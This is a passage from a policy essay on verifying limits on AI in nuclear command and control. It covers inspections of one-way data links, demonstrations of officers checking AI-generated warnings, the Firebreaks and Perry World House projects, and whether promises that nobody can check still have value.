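The first three are the main evidence for a prohibition, and the last two for a firewall. Published doctrine is the easiest to produce and to fake. Training is harder to fake because it involves many people over many years. If one warning crew in five had never practised the required check, observers who chose ten crews at random from a large force would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one such crew (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A country's own reviewers could use the same method, and they are much more likely than outside observers to get permission.

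A one-way link is unusually suitable for inspection because visiting inspectors could check the equipment at each end of the fibre without reading any of the data. They would have to either trust that the equipment contained no hidden transmitter or take apart a unit chosen at random. Inspecting the link would not show whether information was also passing by another route, such as a telephone on the next desk.

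The sign-off procedure would need a live demonstration. Suppose American officers invite Chinese officers to a mock warning centre and give the crew a false AI warning. The visitors see the AI label on the message and watch an officer compare the warning with a separate feed. The officer refuses to sign, so the message goes no further. The visitors would learn that the procedure exists and that at least one crew can follow it. They might also learn that the check takes 70 seconds and relies on two feeds, which would help anyone planning to deceive or overwhelm the real centre. The hosts could use invented timings and generic equipment, but the demonstration would be weaker evidence about the real system.

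*Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a European Leadership Network essay on reducing nuclear risk in the age of AI, suggests what such a demonstration should cover. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Visitors could check that AI-generated assessments are labelled and that a separate data feed is available for challenging them, and could time the decision with a stopwatch. Authority is the hardest condition to demonstrate, because visitors could not observe whether an officer who rejected a warning would suffer for it later.

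### Firebreaks and the Perry World House project

Analysts have only begun to turn such ideas into proposals. The European Leadership Network and its Firebreaks partners plan to test their options for the United States first, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. The project builds on an earlier report from the network, which recommended that governments conduct fail-safe reviews that consider possible malfunctions and take steps to ensure the "relevant level of human control". A government could do both without foreign inspections.

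Perry World House (2026) announced its own project in November to identify near-term and longer-term measures. It sees more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions, and wants proposals that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington could accept. The obstacles it lists include the difficulty of making commitments believable and governments' wish to keep their options open while a technology is new. Because of that wish, it may make sense to seek agreement on tests and procedures before trying to ban particular designs.

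The Arms Control Association's November 2026 feature also looks to cooperative agreements for safeguards, but foreign inspections are an unlikely first step because China is reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces. Berghofer suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states start more modestly by writing a glossary, since "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian. They could then describe the basic principles of their safeguards, including how they prevent new technology from interfering with NC3. A glossary would not verify compliance, but it would help observers at an exercise, who would need to know what the hosts meant by human control before judging whether they had it.

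### Whether unverified promises are worthless

Sceptics can argue that a promise nobody can check has no value. A government that secretly broke it might gain several minutes in a crisis, and because its rivals would know this, they would have to plan as if it had broken the promise. Schwartz and Horowitz also found signs that automated nuclear threats could help a state coerce others, so some governments might want rivals to think they had broken the promise.

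The main reply is that a government's own accidents endanger it whatever its rivals do. If an American AI system falsely reported a Russian attack and the president retaliated, Russian missiles would land on American cities. The United States would therefore have reason to separate AI from launch orders even if Russia did not. An older Nuclear Threat Initiative report on nuclear modernisation adds that untrustworthy automation would reduce both leaders' and adversaries' confidence in a country's weapons, which would weaken deterrence.

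History supports this reply, but it also shows how slowly governments act. The Navy added coded devices to Trident missiles without a treaty requiring them, but only in the late 1990s, more than 30 years after Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American weapons in Europe. NORAD got its separate test facility only after the false alarm of November 1979, which suggests that governments are most likely to act on their fear of accidents just after a near miss.

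This fear may also be weakest in a crisis, when it matters most. Suppose a government believes that automating its launch decision would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental war each year but halve the chance of an enemy first strike. In a quiet year, when it puts the chance of a first strike at 1 in 10,000, automation appears to add 20 times as much risk as it removes. In a crisis year, when its estimate rises to 1 in 20, automation appears to remove 25 times as much risk as it adds. The chance of an accident would also rise in a crisis, but frightened leaders might not allow for that. Safeguards that take months to undo, such as having no connection between the AI and the launch equipment, would therefore be more dependable than an order that a leader could cancel in an afternoon.

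Self-interest also supports some rules much better than others. A state that checks its own warnings protects itself first. It gains less from promising not to send AI agents into a rival's nuclear command network, or not to use AI to track the rival's mobile launchers, because most of the immediate danger falls on the rival. The state still has some reason to hold back, because a frightened rival might launch first. But the rival could not confirm such a promise by visiting a warning centre, and if it found an agent in its network, it might be unable to tell who sent the agent.
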